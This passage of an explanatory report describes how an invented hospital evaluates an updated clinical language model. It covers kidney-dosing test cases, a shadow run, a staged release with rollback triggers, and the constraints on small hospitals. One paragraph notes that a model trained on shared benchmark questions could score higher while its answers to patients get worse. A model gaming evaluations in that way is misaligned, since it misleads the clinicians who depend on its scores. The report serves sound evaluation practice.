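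Rejecting the update would also be premature. The new version is better in the other nine groups taken together, and the kidney result could still be chance. The group with the worst result of ten also tends to look worse than it really is. The old version is still running, so the hospital has time to check whether the kidney result is real.

The hospital should write new kidney-dosing cases. Rerunning the same 150 would show whether the answers vary from run to run, but not whether the poor result was due to chance in which cases were selected. With new cases, the hospital is testing a single question chosen in advance, so it no longer needs the correction for ten groups. It should leave the original 150 out of the new calculation because their poor results prompted the new test.

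The pharmacists first read the 12 lost answers. If most of them used the wrong estimate of kidney function, the vendor could start a repair at once. The new cases should still reflect the full range of kidney questions, or the result will apply only to one kind of mistake.

About 400 new cases are enough for a 5-point margin. If there is no real loss, the update has about a 90% chance of passing. If the true loss is 6.7 points, its chance is about 1 in 1,000. The hospital writes down what it will do before it sees any answers:

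| Possible result on 400 new cases | Change in points (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---:|---|
| 17 lost, 15 gained | −0.5 (−3.3 to +2.3) | Continue to a shadow run |
| 24 lost, 14 gained | −2.5 (−5.5 to +0.5) | Keep kidney questions on the old version and plan a larger test |
| 31 lost, 9 gained | −5.5 (−8.6 to −2.4) | Keep kidney questions on the old version and ask the vendor for a repair |

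After a repair, the hospital would need to test the model on another set of unseen cases, because the vendor might have fixed only the failures it knew about. If the vendor cannot run two versions at once, the hospital has to either keep the old version for everything or switch off kidney questions in the new one. In this example, the hospital gets the first result and proceeds.

### The shadow run

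In a shadow run, the new version answers live questions, but staff see only the old version's answers. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend this silent stage between tests on past records and clinical use, partly because it reveals practical problems that those tests cannot.

The hospital runs both versions on 3,000 questions over two weeks. A language model sorts the pairs of answers by whether they differ in substance, and pharmacists check a sample of the pairs it marked as equivalent. The pharmacists then review all 240 pairs that differ, without knowing which version wrote which answer. They prefer the new version in 118 pairs and the old one in 74, and find no important difference in 48.

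Of the 74 losses, 21 have the same cause. The vendor had set the length limit for the old model, which wrote shorter replies, so the new version's answer stops mid-sentence when a patient takes many medicines. The suite missed the fault because its cases used short medication lists. The vendor raises the limit, the hospital adds longer records to the suite, and the shadow run continues for another week.

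During a shadow run, staff see only the old version's answers. A nurse's second question depends on the answer to the first, so the two versions can be compared fairly only on the opening question of a conversation. A shadow run also cannot show whether staff will misread the new version's answers or trust them too much.

A test that hides the new version's answers from ward staff also needs its own patient safety rules. If the new version correctly warns of a dangerous drug interaction that the old version missed, a pharmacist who reads the warning the same day should be able to call the ward. Leaving all the reviews until the end of the test would be simpler, but the warning would go unread until then.

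### Staged release and rollback

The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests releasing a new tool first to pilot users, then to a department, and then more widely, with closer monitoring at the start. The same sequence suits an update. The invented hospital begins with 20 pharmacists, the staff most likely to recognise a wrong dose. After two weeks it adds the kidney ward and one general ward for another two weeks. Staff on the kidney ward ask many of the questions that caused concern and know the answers well.

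Other wards stay on the old version during this time, which gives the hospital a comparison. If errors rise on both versions in the same week, a new note template or a change in patients is a more likely cause than the update. Before each ward switches, the hospital tells staff which answers have changed, including the longer replies, and that the doubt about kidney doses is unresolved.

The hospital will return to the old version in either of two cases. The first is any confirmed error from the list of errors that no version may make. The second is finding ten or more answers with a serious error in the random sample of 200 that pharmacists check each week. About 2% of the old version's answers contained a serious error, so the pharmacists expect to find around four.

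If the error rate stayed at 2%, ten or more errors would occur by chance in less than 1% of weeks. If it tripled to 6%, the trigger would be reached in about three weeks out of four. The trigger would often miss a rise from 2% to 3%, and detecting that would take a larger sample or several weeks of results. A lower trigger would catch smaller increases but cause more false alarms, and after several needless rollbacks, staff may hesitate at the next one.

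Someone has to be able to act on a trigger at night. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI made more than one group accountable for evaluating it. Shared accountability can work well for a planned review, but not for an urgent decision, so the invented hospital lets the on-call pharmacist switch versions without waiting for a committee.

When a hospital goes back to the previous version, the Council recommends a short retest, because the prompt, the document library or the patient record system may have changed since that version last ran. Staff who had begun to rely on the new version's strengths also need to know that they no longer have them.

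The whole process takes longer than many suppliers allow:

| Step | Weeks |
|---|---:|
| Run the suite and review the changed answers | 1 |
| Write and run the new kidney cases | 3 |
| Shadow run, including the extra week | 3 |
| Staged release | 4 |
| Keep the old version ready after full release | 4 |
| Total | 15 |

Fifteen weeks is 105 days. Anthropic's 60-day minimum would end during the staged release, and the three months that OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o would end soon after the last wards had switched. A hospital should therefore start testing when a new version becomes available, rather than waiting for the supplier to announce the old one's retirement. If a trigger is met after the old version is no longer available, the only safe response may be to turn the tool off, so staff need to know how to work without it.

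### Whether small hospitals can do this

If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to write and check a case, a suite of 1,200 cases takes 200 hours, and the new kidney cases take another 67. A hospital with 25 beds and one or two pharmacists cannot spare that much time for every tool. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are very small and usually remote, were less likely than other hospitals to adopt predictive AI but about equally likely to adopt generative AI, after adjusting for other characteristics. Small hospitals therefore face many of the same updates with far fewer people to test them.

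The Health Sector Coordinating Council proposes basic requirements for small and rural hospitals, and accepts that a vendor's own testing may be enough for simple, low-risk software. CHAI offers free worksheets, registers and checklists that small organisations can use immediately, according to CHCANYS, New York State's association of community health centres. These tools can help a clinic remember to test an update, but the clinic will still need test cases and someone to judge the answers.

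A small hospital could begin with 100 cases, which would take about 17 hours to write. Sixty might cover the most dangerous errors and 40 the tasks its staff do most often. A test this size would reveal a collapse in performance, such as the updated model refusing all questions about opioids, but it could not rule out a loss of several points. The hospital would therefore have to limit the tool to uses where a person checks every output.

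Hospitals could also share the work of writing cases, since most facts about kidney doses are the same everywhere. If 24 hospitals each wrote 50 cases, they would have 1,200 between them for little more than eight hours' work each. The pooled suite would be large enough to detect losses that no small hospital could find alone. Each hospital would still need some cases of its own, because shared cases would not reflect every hospital's forms, units and abbreviations.

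Sharing test cases creates a risk that developers will train on them, deliberately or by accident. The code for Medmarks, for example, is public, and Warner and colleagues offer a subset of its tests for training medical models. That subset has separate training and test questions, which is good practice, but a model trained on the training questions may still improve more at that style of question than at clinical work. If the test questions also entered the training data, a new version could score higher while its answers to real patients got worse.

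Hospitals can reduce the risk by giving the cases to an independent organisation that tests each new version and publishes only the results for each group. Testing a hosted model still means sending the questions to the company that runs it, so they are not entirely secret. The Council's sample contract would help because it forbids a vendor to train or improve models with a customer's data, including inputs, without written consent. The independent organisation would need the same promise from the developer, and it should still replace some of the cases every year.

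The hospital can then use private cases to check the results on shared ones. Suppose a new version gains 6 points on the 1,200 shared cases but loses 1 point on 200 private cases that the hospital has never sent to any outside model. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. The private cases may involve harder tasks, but the hospital would have good reason to distrust the shared score until it had tested more of its own cases.

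One clause in the sample contract treats performance benchmarks as confidential information, so a hospital that signed it might be unable to warn others about a regression it had found. Hospitals that want to share results should ask for an exception before they sign.
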